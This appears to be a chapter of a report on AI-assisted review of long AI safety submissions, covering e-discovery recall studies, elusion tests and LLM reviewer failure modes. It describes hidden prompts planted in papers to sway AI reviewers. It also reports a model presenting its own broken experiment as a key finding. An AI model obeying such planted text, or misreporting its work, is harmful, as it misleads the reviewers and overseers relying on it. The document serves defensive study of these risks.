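Even after a developer has organised its files and listed its claims, the three reviewers in the example still face 50,000 transcripts and 2,000 pages of appendices that they cannot read closely. An AI system can go through all of them, but it is hard to find out what it missed. Lawyers have spent more than fifteen years developing ways to do that.

### Which answers a person can check

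AI can help with most of the reading in a review, but some of its answers are much easier to check than others.

| Task | What the AI returns | How a reviewer checks it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find passages on a subject | A list of pages | Open them | Pages missing from the list |
| Compare two versions | A list of changes | Read the old and new text side by side | Changes missing from the list |
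| Trace a claim to its evidence | The location of a test result | Open it and judge whether it supports the claim | Contrary results elsewhere |
| Spot contradictions | Two passages that conflict | Read both | Conflicts the AI did not report |
| Propose defeaters | Reasons to doubt a claim | Ask an expert to judge each one | Doubts that nobody raised |
| Summarise a section | A few paragraphs | Read the section | Nearly everything, if nobody does |

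Spotting contradictions is probably the best use of AI in reading a long submission. The report and appendices contain 2.6 million possible pairs of pages, far more than people could compare, but a reviewer can check a reported conflict in a minute or two, so a false alarm wastes little time. A search like this would probably have found the two ratings of alignment risk in Anthropic's June card.

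If the AI reports no contradictions, or no evidence against a claim, a reviewer can confirm this only by repeating the search. The team should record such points as "not checked" unless it has measured how often the AI misses things.

Some of these tasks hardly need AI. Ordinary comparison software lists every word that changed between two versions of a document, and AI can then pick out the changes that alter a result or a risk rating. Reviewers can still look through the full list.

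Summaries are the hardest to check. Neil Cameron, a legal technology analyst, points out that researchers can test yes-or-no sorting against an answer key, but that no key exists for a chronology or narrative. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron also passes on a warning from the lawyer and researcher Maura Grossman that a citation shows the system looked at the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly. Reviewers can use a summary to decide what to read, but should not base a finding on it.

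### Recall and precision

Suppose that 1,000 of the 50,000 transcripts are relevant, for example because they show the model trying to get around a restriction. The AI flags 3,000 transcripts, of which 850 are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant transcripts that the AI flags, here 850/1,000, or 85%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are relevant, here 850/3,000, or about 28%.

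Low precision wastes reviewers' time, while low recall means they miss things they needed to know. At two minutes each, the 3,000 flagged transcripts take 100 hours to read. Reviewers would spend most of that time on transcripts that turn out not to matter, but reading all 50,000 would take 1,667 hours.

Reviewers can usually raise recall by telling the system to flag doubtful cases as well. If it has to flag 9,500 transcripts to catch 950 of the 1,000, recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 10%. Reading the flagged transcripts then takes 317 hours.

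### What studies of legal review found

In technology-assisted review, people label a small share of a document collection, and software uses their decisions to sort the rest. Many lawyers assumed that the method was cheaper but less accurate than having people read everything.

Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot tested the assumption in 2010, using documents from the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two teams of professional reviewers each read the same 5,000 documents, and two service providers sorted the collection with software. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, give the results, measured against the documents the company had originally sent to the US Justice Department:

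| Team | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| B | People | 52.9% | 18.3% |
| C | Software | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| D | Software | 52.7% | 29.5% |

The software did about as well as the human reviewers on recall and somewhat better on precision. But the original selection was probably imperfect too. When the researchers instead used a standard based on a senior lawyer's rulings on the disagreements between teams A and B, the teams' recall rose to 77.1% and 83.6%. The choice of standard affected the scores more than whether people or software did the review.

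Grossman and Cormack's own comparison used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. They compared five searches by two teams that used software, one of them Cormack's, with the work of law students and professional reviewers who read without it. The software teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, against 59.3% and 31.7% for the unaided readers. The difference in precision was far too large to be chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. Cormack's team spent about 30 hours on each search.

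The human reviewers made some obvious mistakes. In a search for emails about destroying documents, a professional marked a message that said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as irrelevant. The comparison covers only two teams, so it shows what software-assisted review can achieve but not how well it usually works.

Courts soon accepted the method. Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, provided lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control.

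Newer tools use language models, which follow written instructions and need no labelled examples. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, LinkedIn planned to let such a tool make the final decision about which of 204,444 documents were relevant, with people checking samples. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept this use. The plaintiffs never challenged the use of AI itself, so the ruling provides little evidence about the tool's accuracy.

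*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people at checking lawyers' invoices line by line. The best models reached an F-score, which combines recall and precision, of 81%, compared with 43% for the best group of people. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company with a commercial interest in the result.

A larger test came from the law firm Redgrave in June 2026. It compared a language model tool with an older system that had a team of 24 people, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. The language model took one lawyer 18 hours to run, according to Cameron, and the older process took 1,123 hours. The standard for both was an expert's reading of 1,000 random documents, 73 of which he judged relevant. The language model had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, compared with 64.4% and 39.2% for the older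 process.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that the two systems had different tasks. A document the older system found counted only if a contract lawyer also judged it relevant, but the language model's choices counted without this step.

| Who made the final decision | Recall, language model | Recall, older system |
|---|---|---|
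| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software alone | 88% | 97.2% |

On equal terms, the language model's advantage in recall disappears. However, the older system reached 97.2% recall by passing on 34,409 documents, three-quarters of the collection, which is too many to be much help to reviewers. Cormack and Grossman also report that an older method trained on 2,000 lawyers' decisions did about as well as the language model. They have developed such methods, so they too have a stake in the comparison. Neither side's figures undermine the main practical finding, that software can greatly reduce the reading and still find at least as much as a team of people.

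The expert and the contract lawyers also disagreed about what was relevant. Of the documents that either marked as relevant, only 32% were marked by both. An AI safety team should therefore agree on what makes a transcript relevant before it measures recall. Two reviewers could separately label the same 100 transcripts, then discuss each disagreement and rewrite the labeling instructions.

### Testing what the system discarded

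Reviewers can calculate precision from the transcripts they read, but not recall, because they don't know how many relevant transcripts the system missed. Their impression of a search is a poor guide to its recall. In a 1985 study that Grossman and Cormack describe, skilled searchers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents in a legal case, but they had found 20%.

The usual solution is an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of what the system discarded. Elusion is the share of discarded items that are relevant. In the example, 150 of the 47,000 discarded transcripts are relevant, so elusion is 0.32% and a sample of 1,500 should contain about five relevant transcripts.

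Suppose the reviewers find exactly five. They would estimate that the system missed 5/1,500 × 47,000, or about 157 transcripts, which puts recall at 850/(850 + 157), or 84%. This is close to the true figure, but an estimate based on only five transcripts is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51 missed transcripts to about 365, so recall could be from 70% to 94%.

Luck can also make the system look better than it is. The team has about a one in seven chance of finding two or fewer relevant transcripts in its sample, which would suggest recall of at least 93%. A sample of 6,000 would narrow the range to roughly 78% to 90%, but reading it would take 200 hours instead of 50.

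Claims about statistical accuracy can hide this uncertainty. *Heuristic Stopping Rules for Technology-Assisted Review*, a study of when to end a search, notes that a sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, and that this led to "an odd fixation" on the number. Taken literally, a margin of two percentage points on 47,000 transcripts is 940 transcripts, almost as many as the 1,000 that matter. The actual margin is much smaller when relevant items are rare, but a reader cannot tell this from the stated figure. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) suggests giving the size of the random sample instead of quoting such margins. Reviewers should also report how many relevant items they found in the sample.

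An elusion test cannot detect mistakes by the people who read the flagged items. In the Redgrave study, the older system's elusion test gave a recall of 100%, because the sample of discarded documents contained nothing relevant. True recall was 64%. The contract lawyers had seen many of the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. If the safety reviewers rejected relevant transcripts at the same rate, they would recognise only 561 of the 850 that the AI flagged. Recall for the whole process would be 56%, but an elusion test that found five relevant transcripts in its sample would estimate it at 78%.

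To avoid this, reviewers should also sample both the items people accepted and those they rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented case of five million documents in which this extra sampling lowers estimated recall from 76% to 37%. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but judges have reached the same view. In April 2025, the judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected a company's plan to rely on an elusion sample and ordered it to sample the full set.

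In the example, a second reviewer, without knowing the first reviewers' decisions, could read 200 of the roughly 2,400 flagged transcripts they rejected. This would take about seven hours. If the first reviewers had made mistakes at the rate above, about 24 of the 200 would matter, which is enough to expose the problem.

All these tests require access to the discarded material. In *Schulte*, the judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion figures because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what they received. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the party holding the documents can measure elusion. By contrast, the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed in advance to share their prompts, test results and elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*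 (2026).

An AI developer might likewise use AI to search its own transcripts and send reviewers only the flagged ones. Before the review starts, the review team should secure the right to draw a random sample from the unflagged transcripts and to see the instructions the developer gave the AI.

### Why one missed transcript can matter more

US courts require a search to be reasonable and proportionate to the case, not perfect. A search that finds 85% of the relevant documents would often be good enough, because the facts in a missed email may well appear in other emails, in a contract or in a witness's testimony.

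Whether 85% recall is enough depends on the developer's claim. If the developer claims that its model breaks restrictions in less than 3% of runs, 85% recall is probably enough, because reviewers can adjust for the missing cases. They found 850 cases, so the true number is about 1,000, or 2% of the 50,000 runs. But if the developer claims that its model never tried to disable its monitoring, a single transcript can refute the claim, and the reviewers may have missed it.

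An elusion test is little help here. If the discarded pile contains one decisive transcript, a sample of 1,500 has a 3.2% chance of including it. Even if reviewers find nothing relevant in the sample, they can be 95% confident only that the system missed at most about 94 relevant transcripts.

Overall recall can also hide a failure on the cases that matter most. If ten of the 1,000 relevant transcripts show dangerous behaviour, the AI could miss all ten and still have 85% recall. This may be more likely than it sounds, because reviewers' instructions describe the behaviour they expect, and they may not have thought of the most worrying behaviour.

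The team can reduce this risk by running several searches with differently worded instructions, including one that looks for anything unusual, and by testing each search on known examples of each serious behaviour. Its conclusion should be worded as "We found no attempt to disable monitoring, using a search with an estimated recall of 84%", rather than "There were no such attempts", which the search cannot establish.

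### AI as a reviewer of safety cases

Finding relevant transcripts is a sorting task, but judging a safety case also requires the AI to notice what is missing from an argument. Researchers have only begun to measure how well AI does this.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. The researchers turned standard review criteria into formal rules and asked the models to look for unclear arguments, errors of form, missing information and possible defeaters.

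All four models found some real problems. In a safety case for a drug infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 found that the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no evidence and suggested adding pump test results or a hazard analysis. In a case for self-driving software, it flagged that the same test logs supported two claims and might not be thorough enough for both.

The models also made mistakes. Two claims in the pump case had the same label, G3, and Gemini reported both as unsupported, although one had support. All four models sometimes missed claims that the authors had marked as unfinished, which is one of the easiest faults for a person to spot. They also criticised references to outside documents only because the researchers could not supply those documents.

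Detailed instructions helped considerably. DeepSeek-R1's average score, where lower is better, fell from 2.92 with a plain request to 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. But these scores are one assessor's ratings of how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. Yu and colleagues had no complete list of the faults in each case, so they could not calculate recall (the share of faults found), which is the figure a safety team most needs.

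All four models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these errors. But even a much better model cannot assess evidence it was not given, so reviewers need to supply the cited files along with the argument.

Defeaters are hard to grade even for experts. In one study, two safety experts rated AI-generated defeaters and often disagreed about their quality. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) follows up on this study. It proposes using software to grade defeaters more consistently, and tests this on safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider. Consistent grades would help a team sort a long list, but software can be consistently wrong, so an expert should still decide which doubts to pursue.

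For now, the safest way to use AI on a safety case is to have it add to the reviewers' own list of doubts. The example team could write its list first, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did, then ask an AI for defeaters to each of the 40 load-bearing claims. If the AI proposes five per claim and each takes five minutes to judge, the team would spend about 17 hours judging all 200. One good doubt that nobody had thought of could easily justify that time.

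### What regulators have tried

The FDA launched an AI tool called Elsa in June 2025 for staff including scientific reviewers and investigators. Its uses include summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and writing computer code (McNulty, 2025, *FDA Launches Agency-Wide AI Tool to Aid in Scientific Review*). Reviewers can quickly check a comparison of two labels, but a summary of side effects may leave out an important report.

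The FDA has since connected Elsa to HALO, a platform that combines the agency's data. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects this to change how information reaches reviewers, who previously had to give the tool documents themselves. A reviewer who relies on Elsa to find documents will need to know what share of the relevant ones it finds, as well as how good its answers are.

In its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, lists document review among the tasks it wants to automate. The NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in March 2026 that the agency was taking "small steps" because going too fast could set it back, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*.

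Reviewers are under considerable pressure to work faster. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) contrasts the seven years associated with the NuScale reactor design with the 18 months that an executive order now requires. Dave, who works on the problem at a national laboratory, analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that exchanges of information, such as formal questions and audits, dominate the process. AI could spare regulators and applicants some of these exchanges by finding answers that are already in the file.

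Neither agency appears to have published how often its tools miss something important. The clearest figures are for writing applications. In a demonstration by the US Department of Energy, an AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The department estimates that a human team would need four to six weeks. An expert judged the AI's draft comparable to a normal first draft.

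If AI makes documents much easier to write before it makes them easier to check, reviewers will fall further behind. Submitters who benefit from confusion will add more material, as in Persson's model, and even an honest applicant may do so when an extra chapter takes only a day to write.

### When a computer can check every step

AI has already made it possible to check a mathematical proof far too long for any reviewer to read. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical structures. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. In November 2024, a member of the Lean community (2024), whose users write proofs that a computer can check, thought it would be "hopeless" to ask people to convert the proof into that form because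 of its length.

The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in October 2026, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The AI produces such a version by writing every definition and step in a precise formal language. A separate program, the proof checker, then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Readers still need to trust the checker and confirm that the final statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend, but they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or sample its pages. Another 10,000 pages would give the computer more to check but would hardly add to the readers' work.

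Reviewers cannot check most evidence in an AI safety case this way. A claim such as "no member of the public will get serious help with a biological weapon" contains terms with no agreed formal definition. The evidence for it consists of observations, such as blocked test requests, which do not logically prove that future requests will be blocked too. No one yet has a general way to prove how a large language model will respond to every possible input.

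A proof checker also cannot check whether the starting assumptions are true. A computer could have confirmed every step of an argument built on the Nimrod's non-existent fire suppression system, and the conclusion would still have been wrong.

However, software can check some parts of a submission completely. It can confirm that every claim in the argument has some evidence attached, that each citation leads to a real file, and that the totals in the report match the underlying test records. Engineers might also be able to prove that the code handling public requests always sends them through the filter, but someone would still have to confirm that this is the code the company runs.

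## How AI-assisted review goes wrong

When reviewers use AI to read the parts of a submission that no proof checker can verify, they depend on the AI's judgment. Measuring recall will show how many transcripts the AI misses, but not whether its summaries are misleading or whether the reviewers have stopped thinking for themselves.

### Summaries that drop the qualifications

The words that limit a claim are easy to cut, because the sentence still reads well without them. Suppose a developer writes, "In March, the model refused 196 of 200 test requests." An AI might shorten this to "The model refuses dangerous requests", which loses the number and the date. It might also add that the model is safe to release, which the developer's sentence does not support.

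Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these changes in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out quantities, moved from the past tense to the present or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, and 80 did when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in expert ones.

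The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and Claude models did much better than most of the others, so these rates are a poor guide to current tools. The count is also strict because it includes changes of tense, which are often harmless. In a safety case, however, such a change can matter, because the dispute is often about how far a result applies, such as whether a result for one version of a model also holds for the next.

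Reviewers can test a summary by tracing 20 of its statements back to the report and comparing the numbers, dates and conditions. At five minutes each, this takes less than two hours. It is safer to ask the AI for the developer's exact sentences, with page numbers, and for any sentences that qualify them. Asking the AI to be accurate is not enough. Peters and Chin-Yee had more success reducing the randomness of a model's output, which cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

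### Missing what matters

An AI can report every fact correctly and still put the important one in the wrong place. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

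*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewing AI that made the same mistake could treat a broken test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

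AI models do especially poorly with large collections of files. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models projects built from thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. The 3% figure understates the model's ability, because one missed criterion fails the whole task. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. In Epoch's tests, the best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November.

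More capable models may still favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and could be more so. If a developer used an AI to write its report, reviewers should use a different AI to judge the report.

The example team can check for this failure by asking the AI for the ten most important findings in the submission and comparing its list with the doubts team members wrote down on first reading. If the AI leaves out a doubt the members consider serious, they should look for similar omissions. They should also decide for themselves which claims the submission's conclusions depend on, because if the AI misjudges what is important, everyone will read the wrong pages.

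### Preferring longer or more fluent text

A developer could benefit from padding its report if an AI reader mistook length for quality. Researchers found this bias in models from around 2023, but newer measurements differ on how much of it remains.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges of short written answers and found that the bias towards longer answers was below 0.011 for every model, about a tenth of the size of the effects in older studies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to answers and found much larger effects. On a scale where zero means no preference, three of the five judges favoured the padded version by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it, as they should.

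The two studies used different models and tests, so their figures are not directly comparable. The bias has probably become small in many models but not all. Neither study involved anything as long as a safety report.

Fluent writing can also affect an AI reviewer's judgment. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources on AI in academic publishing, cites experiments in which AI reviewers changed their judgments after a rewrite that added no scientific evidence. Wang and colleagues caution that a higher score does not prove manipulation, since the new version may simply be clearer.

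A team can test in less than an hour whether padding sways its AI's grades. The team gives the AI a two-page argument, then the same argument padded to six pages, and asks each time how strong the evidence is. If the padded version gets a better grade, the team should not let that AI grade anything. The team can still ask it narrow questions, such as where the report gives a filter's failure rate, because a person can check the answer on the page.

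### Sharing the submitter's blind spots

Many developers will probably check their reports with AI before they submit them. The faults that remain are the ones the AI missed, and the reviewers' AI may miss the same ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more alike between models from the same developer. But models from different developers can make very similar mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

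Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8% when their errors correlate at 0.77, compared with 32% for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2.

Pairing models from different families helps a little. In tests of 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that this reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. These figures come from the models' internal signals as they judged whether claims were true, so they give a sense of scale but may not carry over to reading safety reports.

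Suppose a draft contains 100 faults. The developer's AI finds 85 and the developer fixes them, which leaves 15. The reviewers then use another AI that would also have found 85 of the original 100.

| Reviewers' AI | Correlation with the developer's AI | Faults it finds among the remaining 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.36 | About 8 |
| Different family | 0.26 | About 9 |
| Fully independent (no known AI) | 0 | About 13 |

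A second AI is clearly worth using, but one from a different model family finds only about one more fault than one from the same family. If the reviewers used the same model with the same instructions as the developer, they might find almost none of the 15 faults and conclude that the report was excellent.

When two models make the same error, it is hard to notice because their agreement looks like confirmation. The team should record which models agreed on a finding, but should not count their agreement as two independent checks. Human reviewers also have blind spots, but they are less likely than a second model to share the first model's.

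### Submissions written to influence an AI reader

Some academic papers have contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to assess them favourably. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared this practice scientific misconduct in 2025, even though they had banned their reviewers from using AI. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

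A developer can influence an AI reader without hiding anything. It can run its draft through a public model, revise the passages the model criticises, and repeat until the criticism stops. Some of these changes will fix real faults, but others may only remove the wording that drew attention to them. Wang and colleagues warn that tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can try out drafts on those reviewers.

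The review team should therefore keep private which model it uses and what instructions it gives the model until the review is over, then publish both. It should also treat hidden instructions in a submission as grounds for returning it. To detect influence of either kind, a person can assess a random sample of sections without seeing the AI's assessments. If the AI's assessments are consistently more favourable than the person's, the team should stop relying on them and find out why.

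Release decisions should not depend on a score from an AI. If the AI only points people to passages, a developer that influences it can still hide a problem but cannot get the AI to approve the release.

### People who defer to the tool

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A tired reviewer near the end of a 2,300-page file has to make a similar effort to correct each of the AI's mistakes.

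The most detailed experiments with language models involve doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, access to GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care, but the doctors took longer. In the third, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. None of the trials showed doctors with AI doing clearly better than AI alone.

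If a team has measured an AI's accuracy on a task and found it better than its own, overruling the AI may do more harm than good. Deferring is dangerous when nobody has measured the AI's accuracy on the question, which is the case for most of the judgments in a safety review.

Wrong advice can make experts' judgments worse. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered doctors' accuracy, even when the doctors were shown visual explanations of the AI's reasoning. Another medical study is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

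*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows how often experts abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's advice. Pathologists judged tissue samples, then saw advice from an AI tool (not a language model) and could change their minds. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the bad switches more common, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger under it. The ratio of good to bad switches depends on how often the advice is wrong, so it will differ for other tools.

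Some reviewers go further and hand the work to AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026 caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. These reviewers had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. They caught them with a check hidden in the papers, but admit that it may catch only the most careless users, so the true number could be higher.

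NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. He objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML, says most researchers strongly supported it. A safety team is small enough for its members to agree openly to be tested, so it doesn't need to test them secretly.

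The team can measure how much reviewers defer to the AI by inserting ten false statements into its notes. The reviewers agree to the test beforehand but are not told where the false statements are. If the reviewers accept six of the ten, they are not checking the notes properly. Someone then has to remove all ten, including those the reviewers missed.

### When both sides use AI

AI makes long documents easy to write, and reviewers who cannot keep up use AI to read them. Authors who expect an AI reader have less reason to be brief, so they may use AI to write more, which can make reviewers rely more on AI.

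Academic publishing provides the best evidence for the first part of this loop. Wang and colleagues describe a study of the journal Organization Science, where submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT. Much of the increase came from manuscripts with strong signs of AI assistance. Another study estimated that annual growth in submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose from 25% to 59%. Acceptance also became a weaker predictor of a paper's citations, which may mean reviewers had less attention for each paper. Neither study proves that AI caused these changes.

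Producing a paper is now much easier than producing a good one. One automated system wrote 166 complete papers. When reviewers scored 140 of them on a scale like ICLR's, the average score was 3.17, and only 11.4% averaged six.

Conferences have begun to automate reading too. In less than 24 hours, an AI reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26. Survey respondents often rated these reviews as more technically accurate than human ones. The AI didn't score papers or replace any human reviewers.

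The last part of the loop is the least certain. Nobody has established that authors write more because they expect an AI to read their work, and Wang and colleagues found that studies rarely observe a complete sequence of action and response.

US agencies face a similar problem with public comments on proposed rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in July 2026 that AI-written comments make it harder for the IRS to spot duplicates. CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments* reports that one proposed tax rule on digital assets drew more than 44,000 comments, and that IRS officials are considering AI tools to analyse such comments. Other agencies already use such tools. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether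 a commenter supports a rule. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the AI reached its answer.

Some comments may not come from the people whose names are on them. Planning Magazine reports that the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area contacted a small group of people who had apparently emailed comments. Of the five who replied, three said they had sent nothing. The regulator did not establish that AI had written the emails. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

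AI has not flooded every proceeding. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used detection software to examine 144 comments to the US communications regulator. The software rated 91% of them as fully human and only two comments as fully AI-written. The sample is small, the software can be wrong, and an AI wrote the article. But most of the comments came from companies and advocacy groups, so they are more like a developer's safety report than a mass email campaign.

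In one satellite company's filing, people seem to have written the central arguments and used AI for more routine sections. Developers may do the same, which would make routine material even easier to add.

Reworded copies are also a problem for the acceptance check. Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers used AI to produce three reworded versions of a biomedical study. Each version took about two hours, and none set off standard warnings for copied text. Ordinary duplicate-checking software would probably miss such copies in an appendix too.

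### Does cheap reading make flooding harmless?

One view is that better AI will solve document flooding, which was a problem only while people had to do the reading. If an AI can read 10,000 pages as easily as 100, extra pages no longer use up reviewers' hours.

AI can partly counter document flooding by quickly setting aside plainly irrelevant material and by finding a decisive page in an appendix that nobody would have opened. A developer that hides bad news in a long report therefore runs a greater risk of being caught than it would have five years ago.

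But people still have to judge what the AI reports, and that work can grow faster than the file. Suppose the AI searches the example submission's 2.6 million pairs of pages for contradictions and raises a false alarm for one pair in 10,000. The reviewers get about 260 false alarms, which take nine hours to dismiss at two minutes each. If the developer makes the file four times as long, there are 16 times as many pairs, and the reviewers get about 4,200 false alarms, which take 141 hours to dismiss.

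An AI with a hundredth as many false alarms would cut the 141 hours to less than an hour and a half. Whether a long file is harmless therefore depends partly on the AI's false-alarm rate, which the team can measure. It also depends on what the extra pages contain. Irrelevant pages may soon take reviewers almost no time, but each new experiment that supports a claim essential to the safety argument still needs someone who understands it.

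A detailed written reply to public comments used to be reasonable evidence that an agency had considered them. A post for the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that this is no longer true when an AI can read the comments and draft the answers. The post also gives the counterargument that officials often made up their minds early even when they did all the reading themselves. Likewise, a long and polished safety review no longer shows that its authors examined the evidence. The review should state how many hours people spent on each claim that its conclusion depends on.

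### A procedure for AI-assisted review

The example team could use AI in this order:

1. Agree that both sides will disclose their use of AI. The developer states which sections AI wrote or checked, and with which models. The reviewers name their own models and publish their instructions when the review is finished.
2. Choose two models from different developers, neither of them a model the submitter used.
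3. Plant 20 errors in a copy of the submission, such as changed numbers, missing qualifications and contradictions between distant pages. Someone outside the review team should choose them. If the AI finds 17, its estimated recall for such errors is 85%, but with only 20 errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Keep the copy separate so that nobody blames the developer for the planted errors.
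4. Require a quotation and page number for every AI finding. Ordinary software can confirm that the words are on the page, and reviewers can discard findings that fail this test.
5. Have people read every load-bearing claim and its evidence, and write down their judgment before they see the AI's.
6. Ask anyone who then changes their judgment to give a reason, and have a colleague check it.

Two reviewers checking 40 claims make 80 judgments. If they change their judgments as often as the pathologists did, they will change about ten, and rechecking those at half an hour each will take five hours. Planting the errors, at 15 minutes each, will take another five. The team has already planned for the reading in step 5, so the extra safeguards should take well under a tenth of the plan's 405 hours.

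The evidence for these safeguards is uneven.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models from different developers | Tests on 15 models show that mixing families reduces shared errors but leaves most of them. |
| Planted errors | ICML's hidden check caught hundreds of reviewers who broke its rules. It did not measure how well AI finds faults. |
| Quotations with page numbers | Software can check every quotation, but cannot tell whether the AI left out a more important passage. |
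| People reading every load-bearing claim | The support is indirect. The pathology study shows that experts can have the right answer before an AI changes their minds. |
| Disclosure by both sides | Conferences have adopted rules, but a rule does not show that reviews improve. |

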